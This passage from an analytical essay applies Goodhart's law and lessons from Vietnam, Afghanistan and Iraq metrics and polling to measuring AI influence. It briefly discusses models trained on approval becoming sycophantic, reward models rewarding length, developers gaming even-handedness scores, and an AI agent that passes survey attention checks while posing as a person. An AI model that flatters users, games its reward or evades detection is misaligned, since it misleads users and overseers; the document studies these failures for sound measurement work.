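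*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to correct, because an analyst who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them, as the formula does. How well this works depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors only weaken the proxy, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top scorers can mean worse results. Body counts may have had this problem, because a unit could easily report ten times as many enemy dead as its neighbours but could rarely kill that many.

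*Pushing a proxy out of range* (extremal Goodhart) means relying on a proxy at extreme values, where it no longer tracks the goal. In contested parts of South Vietnam, fewer attacks usually meant better security, but a commander who picked the quietest hamlets would have included some that the insurgents already held. User approval of a chatbot could fail in the same way. People generally approve of clear, accurate answers, so approval is a fair guide to quality among ordinary models, but a developer that keeps selecting for it may end up with a model that agrees with whatever the user says.

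Afghan aid programs risked causal Goodhart, which means acting on a proxy that does not cause the goal. Officials counted roads built and children educated. Roads are easier to build where people already support the government, so districts with many new roads may well be friendlier, but paying for a road in a hostile district won't necessarily make it friendly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. A model trained to score well with that system would then write longer answers that are no better.

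*Deliberate manipulation* (adversarial Goodhart) requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story about colonial India, possibly a legend, in which officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Soldiers who counted dead farmers as guerrillas were responding to a similar incentive. People have used the long dash as a sign of machine-written text, and OpenAI found propagandists deleting the dashes from articles ChatGPT had written for them. A monitor who counted dashes to estimate how much online text comes from AI would have missed those articles.

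### Counting disrupted influence operations

OpenAI regularly reports on people it has banned for misusing its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven case studies, four of them about covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake research institute.

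A total of such cases includes only the operations that one company's investigators caught on its own models. Suppose that all 50 operations in one year use a developer's models, and it catches 20. The next year there are 100 operations, but 70 of them run on other models, and the developer catches 24 of the remaining 30. Its count has risen by a fifth and its catch rate on its own models has doubled, but the number of operations missing from its count has grown from 30 to 76.

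This kind of shift is realistic. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway. The user's reports on wider operations mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. In a tally of refusals, this would count as a success. The campaign does seem to have failed, but for reasons other than the refusal. OpenAI found videos with single-digit views, and the user complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

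A developer can present a high count as vigilance and a low one as proof that its product is hard to abuse. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has manipulated the number, and its reports contain more than counts. Like the best advisers' reports from Vietnam, they describe each case, including what investigators could not confirm. OpenAI also rates most of the influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign has spread. It placed the Russian institute at the low end of Category 3, with activity on several platforms and some sign of reaching real audiences. Two campaigns in the February report reached the low end of Category 4 because ordinary news sites had carried some of their articles.

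The scale is a better indicator than the number of bans, but it measures reach, not whether readers believed anything. Reach has little to do with how much text an operation generates. One Russian operator produced seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57, mostly, it seems, because the account that posted the first had over 600,000 followers and the account that posted the second had 827.

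Propagandists also count activity, much as militaries counted bodies. Instructions for a campaign in Argentina required every fake account to post 20 times a day and staff to send daily progress reports. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, and OpenAI judged that the work seemed designed more to look like engagement than to achieve it. A contractor paid for volume would have an incentive to work this way.

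The larger omission from threat reports is the AI system's ordinary influence on its users. The reports cover outsiders who misuse a model, so if a chatbot gradually moved a hundred million honest users towards one view of immigration, the reported number of disrupted operations would not change.

### Even-handedness scores and user approval

A typical test of political even-handedness gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. A grader, often another AI model, checks whether the two answers are equally willing, detailed and respectful. The score is the share of pairs that pass. Developers usually choose the questions themselves, and they want a high score because politicians and customers accuse them of bias.

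Such a test is useful, because a model that refuses one side's requests has a real fault. But a model can score well and still influence people a great deal. It can pass on essays but slant the posts it edits, as Tsirtsis and colleagues observed with atheism. It can also be equally persuasive on both sides, which could push two halves of a population further apart if each user asks only for arguments that support what they already think.

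The score also leaves out exposure. Suppose a developer halves the average slant of its model's answers while the number of political questions triples. If effects simply add up, total influence rises by half even though the score improves. Real effects probably do not simply add up, because the hundredth answer on a topic may change less than the first, but scoring answers one at a time cannot measure how their effects accumulate.

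User approval, collected through thumbs-up buttons or votes between two answers, records what people liked at the time. It benefits developers directly because satisfied users return, and it can help developers find rude or useless answers. But it is a poor way to check for influence, because people persuaded by a chatbot will often think its answer was good. In Naaman's autocomplete experiment, most people who wrote with the slanted assistant called its suggestions balanced. If a model became better at changing people's minds in ways they liked, approval could rise along with its influence.

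### Remedies and their costs

Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) collect remedies for military analysts in *Goodhart's Law*, which they wrote for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy. Their first recommendation is to measure effects instead of activity wherever possible, because effects are harder to fake, though also harder to measure. They say little about the drawbacks of their remedies, noting only that these burden managers who are short of money and time, and that managers may dismiss the benefits because they come later. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) is more specific about the trade-offs.

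CNA recommends using data that the organisation being measured did not generate. The 1967 villager interviews provided such data, but they required separate field teams, who could not enter the most dangerous hamlets. Manheim warns that new data sources fail in unfamiliar ways. Outside researchers can survey AI users, but they cannot see most conversations unless the company or the users share them, and if the company chooses the sample, the organisation being measured again controls the data.

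Stumborg and colleagues also advise measuring all the relevant characteristics of a system instead of a few, which makes it harder to raise the score by neglecting what isn't measured. But this advice could lead a headquarters to require 2,000 metrics. Manheim points out that each added metric needs its own check for gaming, so a short, verified list is probably better than a long one that people don't have time to fill in honestly.

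Another remedy is to change the measures at random. A developer cannot train its model on the answers if it does not know which questions next year's test will contain. But people may see random measures as unfair, and they may stop trying if they cannot tell what will count. Changing the measures also makes scores from different years hard to compare, which is a serious problem when the effect being measured takes years to appear. An assessor could keep a few questions fixed and draw the others at random, accepting that developers will learn the fixed ones. A widening gap between the two sets of scores would then be a sign of gaming.

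Finally, CNA suggests red-teaming a measure, which means asking people to try to game it before anyone relies on it. For an even-handedness score, engineers could spend two weeks trying to raise the score while making the model more persuasive for one side. If they succeed easily, the score is not a reliable guide to influence. Red-teaming takes skilled people, and Manheim notes that organisations often do such exercises badly. Organisations are also tempted to close every loophole they find with a rule. If the engineers found that the model could pass by adding a token counterargument, the assessor might require equal space for both sides, which would make answers worse wherever the evidence clearly favours one of them.

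## Combining many indicators into one score

Military staffs combine metrics because nobody can read 2,000 of them. In South Vietnam, they combined the grades of about 12,000 hamlets into one pacification figure for the whole country. Connable, in the volume edited by Williams and colleagues, calls this figure precise but not accurate and writes that officials used it to show progress to a hundredth of a percentage point.

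A hundredth of a percentage point of 12,000 hamlets is 1.2 hamlets, so the figure could register a change in about one hamlet. But in the 1967 interviews, advisers and villagers differed by more than a letter grade on 31 percent of hamlets. If that sample was typical, they would have differed that much on about 3,700 hamlets nationally. The adviser's grade would have been higher for about 3,500 of these, so the differences would not have cancelled out.

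The figure's meaning was also unclear, despite its decimal places. Hunt writes in *New Directions* that the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that claims based on them met with scepticism. One possible ambiguity is whether a percentage refers to hamlets or people, because a hamlet could have fewer than 50 people or as many as 20,000. If nine hamlets of 100 people each are secure and a tenth hamlet of 9,100 people is not, then 90 percent of the hamlets are secure but only 9 percent of the people are.

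### Averaging letter grades

Letter grades are ordinal, so they rank hamlets without showing how far apart they are. The computer in Saigon converted A to E into 5 to 1, which made the step from E to D equal to the step from B to A. But advisers told Pool and colleagues that there were significant gaps between neighbouring grades, especially for economic and political development.

*Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken* (Downes-Martin, 2011) describes the same practice four decades later. Downes-Martin spent time with a Marine headquarters in Afghanistan and saw staffs code answers from one to five and then average the codes. He calls this "junk arithmetic" and compares it to adding up officers' pay grades, as if a captain (O-3) and a major (O-4) together made a brigadier general (O-7).

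Suppose that one district has ten hamlets, all graded C, and another has five graded A and five graded E. If grades run from 5 points for an A to 1 for an E, both districts average 3.0. The first is mediocre everywhere, while half of the second is safe and insurgents move freely in the other half, so the two need different policies. The tie also depends on how many points each grade is worth. The second district would fall below the first, to 2.5, if an E were worth 0, and rise above it, to 4.0, if an A were worth 7.

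Some comparisons of averages come out the same however the grades are spaced, so Downes-Martin is too strict in considering every average of such codes meaningless. If district X has at least as large a share of its hamlets as district Y at B or above, at C or above, and so on for every grade, X will average at least as high as Y under any scoring that gives more points to higher grades. An analyst can check this condition quickly. Where it fails, it is safer to report how many hamlets got each grade.

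### Choosing the weights

The HES gave its 18 indicators equal weight, nine for security and nine for development. Choosing equal weights could change a hamlet's grade. Take a hamlet with a D on eight security indicators, a C on the ninth and an A on every development indicator. Its average is 64/18, or 3.56, which earns a B. If security counted twice as much as development, the average would be 3.07 and the hamlet would get a C. Probably few hamlets were this lopsided, but a smaller imbalance could also change a grade.

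Analysts can justify a set of weights only if they know how much each factor contributes to the final outcome. Downes-Martin argues that nobody knew this in Afghanistan. The war was not over, so analysts had no final outcome for any of the country's roughly 400 districts. He compares them to Robert Norton, a seventeenth-century gunner who could measure the weight of a cannonball and the angle of the barrel but, without a theory of ballistics, had to judge for himself where the shot would land. Regional commands still combined their ratings for security, governance and development into an overall rating, which happened to fall at the midpoint of the three. Their briefers struggled to explain in operational terms why a place had received its overall rating.

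### Missing places and upward drift

An average can also rise because bad cases drop out of it. Hamlets under enemy control received a label instead of grades. A district with eight C hamlets and two E hamlets, for example, would average 2.6. If the insurgents took full control of the two E hamlets, the average of the remaining grades would rise to 3.0, although the district had become less secure. Reporting the share of all hamlets in each category, including those without grades, avoids this error.

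Unvisited hamlets caused a different problem because they still counted toward the average. Connable suspects that advisers tended to repeat or slightly raise these hamlets' grades. Even a weak tendency to raise them would add up. Suppose 70 of 100 hamlets go unvisited, and each of those 70 has a 2 percent chance every month of moving up a grade and no chance of moving down. The expected number of upgrades is 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 a month, so the average rises by 0.014 grades a month, ignoring the ceiling at A. A district that began at 3.0 would pass 3.5 and become a B after three years, though nothing had changed there.

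Adding more hamlets would make the false trend look more convincing. With 100 hamlets, chance would typically move the five-year rise about 0.09 above or below 0.84. With 12,000 hamlets and the same habits, chance would move it by less than 0.01, and the national figure would climb almost in a straight line, which a general might take as a sign of good data.

Most advisers in 1967 admitted to leaving fewer than 70 of every 100 hamlets unvisited. If 30 were unvisited, the rise would be 0.36 grades in five years, still enough to look like modest success. Separate averages for visited and unvisited hamlets would have helped analysts tell such drift from real improvement. If only the unvisited hamlets were improving, analysts would have had good reason to distrust the trend.

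Pool and colleagues similarly suggested that advisers put an asterisk beside any grade they had changed because they had learned more about a hamlet, so that staff in Saigon would not mistake the new grade for a change in the hamlet itself. Advisers could already record how confident they were in their ratings, but 27 of the 40 interviewed thought this had little or no value, mostly because the categories were ambiguous.

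### Five colours on a map

In Afghanistan, senior commanders usually saw the results as a map with each district in one of five colours. The scale came from a model that divided a population into five groups, from active supporters of the government to active supporters of the insurgency. Staffs turned these groups into a five-point scale and gave each whole district one rating. Downes-Martin asked how they would show a district where half the people actively supported the government and half actively supported the insurgency. One staff proposed colouring it neutral, as if everyone there were undecided.

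Averaging can remove this kind of disagreement before anyone draws a map. Pool and colleagues themselves averaged villagers' answers. In their example, two villagers' answers imply a D, one a C and two a B, so the hamlet gets a C, a grade that only one of the five accounts supports.

Totals can also hide shortages. Downes-Martin examined a claim that the Afghan police were "nearly 100 percent filled" and found too many patrolmen and too few officers and sergeants. For example, a force with posts for 800 patrolmen and 200 leaders would be 99 percent full if it had 880 patrolmen and 110 leaders, but it would lack almost half its leaders. He also saw a dashboard that let staff mark a trend as improving, static or declining, but not as unknown. The officer in charge explained that the military does not like to admit ignorance, so staff chose one of the three and added a caveat.

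Rounding to a few categories had serious consequences in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe a later scoring method that combined 169 questions into a continuous security score from 1 to 5. The computer rounded this to a whole number before printing it, so hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51 would appear as a 2 and a 3, even though the difference was probably much smaller than the errors in the advisers' answers. Air Force planners used the printed score as one factor in choosing where to bomb, and hamlets just below a rounding threshold were significantly more likely to be hit than those just above it. The bombing made security worse, which lowered the next quarter's score and made more bombing likely.

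### When errors cancel

Decision makers still need summaries. In *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment*, Zvijac (2012) observes that long lists of indicators make it hard for policymakers to identify priorities, and that too many metrics are as unhelpful as none. Combining data also makes random errors partly cancel. If n grades have independent errors of typical size s, the error in their average is about s/√n.

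The important condition is independence. The table assumes that 250 advisers each grade about 50 hamlets and make three kinds of error. The starting sizes of the errors are invented, and all figures are in letter grades.

| Kind of error | One hamlet | One district | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes about each hamlet | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Each adviser's own leniency or strictness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
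| A lean that all advisers share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Independent mistakes are the largest problem in a single hamlet's score, but they almost disappear in the national figure. An adviser's leniency affects every hamlet he grades, so it cancels out only when analysts combine scores from many advisers. A bias that all advisers share, which could come from a badly worded form or a general reluctance to report bad news, never cancels out.

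Pool and colleagues concluded that a hamlet's combined score was reliable enough to use but that some of its separate indicators were questionable. Their data only partly support this. The combined score correlated with hamlet chiefs' accounts at .35, compared with .53 for the security factors alone, so adding the weaker development factors may have made the score less accurate. At district level, the adviser's average differed from the analysts' by more than a letter grade in eight of 28 districts, and the adviser's was higher in seven of those eight. Independent errors would probably have been more evenly split between high and low. This suggests that either the advisers shared an optimistic bias or the analysts shared a pessimistic one, and averaging would not have removed either bias.

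### Opposite shifts and growing sameness

AI could easily influence people in ways that leave an average unchanged. Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with its users, and people's support for immigration is measured on a five-point scale. The more favourable half of the population moves from an average of 3.5 to 3.8, and the other half from 2.5 to 2.2. The overall average stays at 3.0, so an official who tracked only that figure would conclude that nothing had happened.

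Estimating the change in each subgroup, here +0.3 and −0.3, solves this problem but needs a larger sample. The difference between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall average, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many people. Analysts should also choose the groups in advance. If they try 20 unrelated ways of dividing a population that has not changed, they can expect about one "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.

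People may also become more alike. If half of a country's writers average 10 words a sentence and the other half 30, and all of them adopt an assistant's habit of writing 20, the national average stays at 20 but the variety disappears. The formula Tsirtsis and colleagues proposed for AI-edited posts implies the same effect. If the AI's neutral position equals the population's average opinion, editing leaves the average unchanged but multiplies the variance by m², where m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit. If m is 0.9, one round of editing removes 19 percent of the variance.

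Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out people's answers are. The next table shows 100 people's answers on a five-point scale, before and after two possible changes.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| More alike | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| More divided | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

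A third statistic measures the distance between two whole distributions. The simplest version adds up the differences in each column and halves the total. Between the start and "more alike" the differences are 15, 0, 30, 0 and 15, so the distance is 30, which means that at least 30 of the 100 people must have changed their answers. The distance from the start to "more divided" is also 30, so this statistic detects both changes but, unlike the variance, does not distinguish between them. However, it avoids the variance's assumption that the steps between answers are equal, which is the fault Downes-Martin found in averaged ratings.

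Some changes would not appear in any of the national statistics. If young people became as conservative as old people had been, and an equal number of old people became as liberal as the young had been, the national distribution would stay the same. Only the subgroup effects, or repeated interviews with the same people, would show the change.

Random error is also a bigger problem for these statistics than for an average, because it tends to cancel in a mean but adds to the variance. If people's real opinions have a variance of 1.2 and a confusing question adds 0.8 of noise, the measured variance will be 2.0. A clearer question that adds only 0.3 would lower it to 1.5, and an analyst could mistake the better wording for opinions becoming more alike. Random error also inflates distances, because they can never be negative. Two polls of 1,000 people from the unchanged population in the table's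 first row would appear, on average, about 4 percentage points apart. An analyst therefore needs to know how far apart two samples from the same week would be before interpreting a gap between two years.

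## Surveys of the population

Statistics about public opinion depend on who answers and whether they answer truthfully. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, pollsters could not reach many of the people they wanted to question, and those they reached often had good reason to hide their views.

### Disguised interviewers in Vietnam

Villagers' accounts had barely matched the advisers' hamlet grades in 1967, which was a strong reason to survey villagers regularly. From January 1970, the American pacification staff and a South Vietnamese government council surveyed them every month through the Pacification Attitude Analysis System (PAAS). *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the Pentagon's analyses of the results.

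Up to 100 Vietnamese interviewers worked in 30 to 33 provinces. They memorised the questions, entered a hamlet in teams of three with a cover story that hid their link to the government, and asked the questions in the course of conversation. Afterwards they sorted what they had heard into fixed categories. The Pentagon's analysts thought this was probably the only way to get frank answers, but they also saw drawbacks. Interviewers recorded what they thought a villager had meant, in reply to a question they had phrased themselves. Villagers also noticed that a stranger was curious about security and politics, and many probably guessed whom he worked for.

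About 3,000 people took part each month, but most answered questions on only one of three topics, which left roughly 30 answers per topic in each province. Even a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and these samples weren't random because the interviewers filled quotas. In October 1970, hamlets graded C had 18 percent of the rural population but supplied 37 percent of the respondents. The analysts reweighted most months' figures to match where people lived, which probably corrected some of the imbalance.

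Some of the results look sensible. The share of respondents who felt that security had improved over the past month fell from 43 to 35 percent in the second quarter of 1970, when enemy attacks rose from about 259 to 436 a month. The share recovered when attacks became less frequent. In August, respondents predicted the top three tickets in the Senate election in the correct order. But in 37 hamlets with interviews before and after a terrorist incident, more people afterwards said security was better (47 percent) than said it was worse (41 percent), and the analysts could not explain why.

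The answers about how the war would end are harder to believe. In each of the last three months of 1970, about a third of respondents expected the government to win militarily, while the share who predicted a Viet Cong victory rounded to zero. Yet in October, 59 percent said that Viet Cong could enter their hamlet at night. Some of these people must have thought that the insurgents might win. In every quarter, more than 60 percent rated the National Police ineffective, so respondents were willing to criticise the government on smaller matters. Caution therefore seems to have affected the answers to some questions much more than others, and no single correction could have removed its effect.

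Who asks the questions also matters. The television network CBS commissioned a poll of 1,413 people in the winter of 1966–67 without telling American or South Vietnamese officials. When respondents were asked for their first wish for their country, 81 percent chose peace and 4 percent chose victory. However, the pollsters worked only in secure areas and interviewed too few farmers and too few men of military age, the people whose loyalty mattered most to both sides.

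### Polls in Afghanistan

By 2012 Afghans were answering a quarterly poll for the NATO-led force, an annual one for the Asia Foundation, and others for broadcasters, ministries and aid groups. Katherine Banko, a Canadian defence scientist, reviews these polls in her chapter of the volume edited by Williams and colleagues.

The first difficulty was reaching respondents. Interviewers went on foot or by donkey where there were no roads, and often worked only around midday, when it was least dangerous. Some hid from insurgents or hired local people to protect them. Carrying a briefcase full of completed questionnaires could get an interviewer killed. In the worst places, survey teams abandoned the planned sample and questioned passers-by who were willing to talk. The districts they could enter also changed from year to year, so a national trend might reflect differences in which districts were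 surveyed rather than a change in opinion.

Interviews were rarely private, with 2 to 15 people often present. In the Asia Foundation's 2012 poll, more than half of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable criticising the government in public. Later in the same interview, 80 percent said the government was doing a good or very good job. Banko attributes this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that listeners will approve of. Some of the 80 percent may have been sincere, but there is no way to tell from the poll how many were.

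Pollsters in Kandahar province tried asking about support for the Taliban indirectly. Few people said that they supported the Taliban themselves, but more than 70 percent said that others in their community did. Banko warns that the indirect question does not measure the respondent's own opinion. It may not measure the level of support either, because if one villager in ten backed the Taliban and everyone knew it, every respondent could truthfully answer yes.

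Many people avoided the most sensitive questions, such as whether girls went to school or whether foreign troops treated people with respect. A rise in refusals may mean that fear is spreading. But the contractor had combined "refused to answer" with "don't know" and other responses, so analysts could not tell frightened people from uninformed ones.

### Invented interviews in Iraq

An interviewer who is afraid to visit a neighbourhood can also stay at home and fill in the forms himself. Steven Koczela noticed odd patterns in Iraqi data while working as a contractor on State Department polls. In 2011 he and the economist Michael Spagat examined five polls from 2005 to 2008. The companies D3 Systems and KA Research had done the fieldwork for a US government broadcasting agency and a programme at the University of Maryland.

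The data included a code number for the supervisor of each interview, and the anomalies clustered around certain supervisors. These supervisors' share of the interviews grew from about 16 percent in 2005 to about 44 percent in 2008, according to *Censorship and Self-Censorship in Research on the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2016). The table draws on *Suspicious supervisors and suspect surveys* (Spagat, Sense About Science USA, 2016) and *Fake Data and the War in Iraq* (Spagat, 2019).

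| Result | Suspicious supervisors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a short-wave radio | 684 of 684 | about 40 percent under other supervisors |
| Correlation between two answers to nearly the same question | −0.02 | 0.52 under other supervisors |
| Says US withdrawal would have no effect on violence | 0 of 180 | 42 of 381 under other supervisors |
| Calls the water supply good or very good | 0 of 443 | 1,166 of 1,771 in another company's survey |

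All 684 radio owners also said that they never listened to short-wave radio. Spagat calculates that the chance of none of 180 people choosing "no effect" was less than one in a billion. This overstates the evidence because he assumes that people answered independently, and Banko notes that people questioned by the same interviewer tend to give similar answers. The water figures come from a stronger test, in which a second company gave the same questionnaire to people in the same regions at the same time. Under the suspect supervisors, 245 people called the water supply poor and 198 called it very poor. The same split appears for electricity, landlines, mobile phones, rubbish collection and traffic management, which would be very unlikely if real people had answered.

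D3 threatened to sue. Langer Research Associates, a polling firm that had used the two companies' Iraqi fieldwork, called the accusations baseless in *Reply to Spagat* (2016) and objected that other supervisors also had answer options that nobody chose. D3's lawyers added that the researchers had grouped the supervisors artificially. The lawyers' objection is reasonable in principle, because a group made up of the oddest-looking supervisors will look odd. Spagat replied that his suspicious supervisors had two to four times as many unused options as the others, after adjusting for their numbers of respondents, and that Langer's critique did not explain the contradictory answers. Fabrication is by far the most likely explanation for these interviews.

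It is less clear how much harm any invented answers did. Spagat accepts that such answers can be roughly in line with reality. He could not obtain the data from the prize-winning polls that the same companies conducted for ABC News and its partners. The State Department told Morris that it had not concluded that any of its Iraqi survey data was fabricated (*It has been over a year since the US State Department said*). Officials had little reason to investigate data that pleased them. Morris quotes an Army colonel who advised commanders in Afghanistan and called surveys there "totally unreliable", but said they "reinforced that everything we were doing was right".

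### The near-duplicate test

The Iraqi fabricators were careless. A more careful cheat would copy a genuine interview and change a few answers, which would preserve the normal relationships between answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, propose a test to catch this. For each respondent, a program finds the other respondent with the most similar answers and counts the two as near-duplicates if they match on more than 85 percent of questions. A survey fails the test if more than 5 percent of respondents have a near-duplicate.

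The threshold came partly from simulations in which 1,000 people answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random and almost no pair matched that closely. Kuriakose and Robbins then tested more than 1,000 real surveys, and nearly one in five failed. Spagat's *Comment on "Don't Get Duped"* reports that a quarter of surveys failed outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared with 4 percent inside it.

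Pew Research Center, whose own surveys were among those tested, disputed the result. *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) points out that the simulation gave every question an even split, while real surveys contain many questions on which most people agree. Two random people agree half the time on an evenly split question, but 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) on one that splits 90 to 10. With 100 questions of the second kind, and assuming independent answers, about 18 percent of all pairs would match on more than 85. In a sample of 1,000, almost everyone would have a near-duplicate even though nobody had cheated.

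Simmons and colleagues found that the test also flagged American telephone surveys with closely monitored interviewers. Pew Research Center (2016) found, in a follow-up analysis of 367 datasets, more near-duplicates in larger samples and fewer in surveys that offered more answer options, as one would expect from honest data.

Robbins defends the test in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He writes that 85 percent "is not a magic number" and that a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. The Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, used the test to find a small set of fabricated interviews in one country. The test is useful for screening, but the figure of one in five shouldn't be read as the share of surveys that contain fraud. Simmons and colleagues summarise earlier studies of large surveys, which rarely found that more than 5 percent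 of interviews were false.

### Questions that conceal the answer

Catching dishonest interviewers does not help with honest interviewers and frightened respondents. Researchers have developed two kinds of question for that problem.

In a *list experiment*, one random group hears a list of ordinary items, and another hears the same list with a sensitive item added. Respondents say how many items they support but not which ones. Suppose the ordinary list names three organisations, and people support 1.80 of them on average. The second group, whose list also includes the Taliban, supports 2.05 on average. The groups differ only by chance and by the extra item, so the difference of 0.25 implies that about 25 percent of people support the Taliban.

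This privacy reduces precision. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the counts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8²/500 + 0.8²/500) = 0.099

or about 10 percentage points, so true support could easily be anywhere from 15 to 35 percent. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of under 3 points. The list experiment is worth using only when people lie a good deal. In this example, if false answers shifted the direct result by less than about 5 points, the direct question would usually come closer to the truth.

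In an *endorsement experiment*, researchers study opinion of a sensitive group without asking anyone about it. Everyone rates the same policy, but some people are told that the group supports it. If they rate the policy higher than the others do, the difference suggests that they think well of the group.

Lyall, Blair and Imai used this method in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), surveying 2,754 men in 204 villages in Afghanistan's Pashtun heartland, where the Taliban was strongest. The men rated four proposals, including prison reform and direct elections to district councils. One randomly chosen group heard the proposals alone, another heard that the NATO-led force backed them, and a third heard that the Taliban did. Men who reported that the NATO-led force had harmed them or their families supported it less and the Taliban more. But men who reported harm by the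 Taliban did not support the NATO-led force more. If this is right, foreign troops who lost support by harming civilians could not regain it when the Taliban harmed civilians too.

The researchers assigned the endorsements at random but could not do the same with harm, so villages that foreign troops attacked may already have differed from others in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. An endorsement effect is also difficult to convert into a percentage of supporters, and it may partly reflect respondents' guesses about what a proposal would mean if the endorser carried it out.

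The same survey included list experiments, described in *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014). The two methods found similar patterns of support for the NATO-led force. The list that included the Taliban failed because no respondent who heard it answered zero or four. Four would have revealed support for the Taliban and zero a lack of it, so respondents seem to have avoided both answers.

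Researchers could adapt both methods to AI. A list could include "voted differently after talking to a chatbot", which some people might be embarrassed to admit. In an endorsement experiment, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a leading AI model recommends a policy. This would measure how much authority people give AI now, and repeating it each year would show whether that authority was growing. Neither method would detect an influence that people were unaware of.

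### What surveys of AI users record

Large surveys of AI users mostly measure use, trust and reliance. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. The *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher) found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year, and weekly use for finding information from 11 to 24 percent.

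These figures are valuable as measures of exposure, but even for that they have gaps. People forget events when asked about long periods and, as Banko notes, tend to over-report them when asked about short ones. They also cannot report exposure they don't recognise, such as reading a friend's post that a chatbot has rewritten.

Trust is as poor a measure of influence as usage, since a user who distrusts chatbots in general may still come to believe many small claims from one. Questions about reliance are better. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two thirds of employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking it. But the question does not distinguish between copying an unchecked spreadsheet formula, which changes nobody's beliefs, and accepting an unchecked account of a war.

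Surveys can go further by comparing users with non-users, but a difference between the groups doesn't show what caused it. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* described a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friendship may have made them lonelier, perhaps by replacing time with other people. Or lonely people may have been more likely to look for an AI friend. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also have caused both.

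The second explanation could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use AI as a friend. A third of the 300 users would be lonely, compared with a seventh of the 700 non-users. Users would be more than twice as likely to be lonely even if AI had affected nobody's loneliness. The survey would look much the same even if chatbots were comforting them. Interviewing the same people again would help by showing whether loneliness or AI use came first, but a third factor could still explain both.

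### Whether people notice

A survey could ask people whether AI has changed their views, but psychologists have long doubted such answers. In a 1977 review that Banko cites, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson describe a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

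More recent evidence on AI, including Naaman's autocomplete experiment, supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right, yet they considered it about as objective as others considered a version that did not flatter. These experiments were short. People might notice over months what they missed in ten minutes, or gradual change might be even harder to notice.

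People can also make the opposite mistake and credit a chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose AI has shifted the views of 10 users in 100, and 2 of them realise it. If 9 of the other 90 wrongly believe that AI has changed their minds, 11 percent of users will report being influenced. That is close to the true figure of 10 percent, but 9 of those 11 people are wrong, so a researcher who studied them to learn how AI persuades would mostly be studying people it had not persuaded. A better survey would measure opinions at several dates and treat people's explanations of any change as separate data.

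### Survey answers written by AI

Online surveys avoid the crowded rooms and frightened interviewers of Afghanistan, but researchers can't easily tell who is answering them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. It remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the education level of the person it was imitating. He also calculated that seven national polls before the 2024 US election were so close that 10 to 52 false responses could have changed which candidate led in each.

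Westwood showed that the attack works but did not measure how often it happens. A 2026 literature review by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, mentions case studies in which the share of usable responses fell from roughly 75 percent to 10 percent in recent years. These case studies cover a few unusual surveys, and ordinary fraud by people seeking payment also contributes to such losses.

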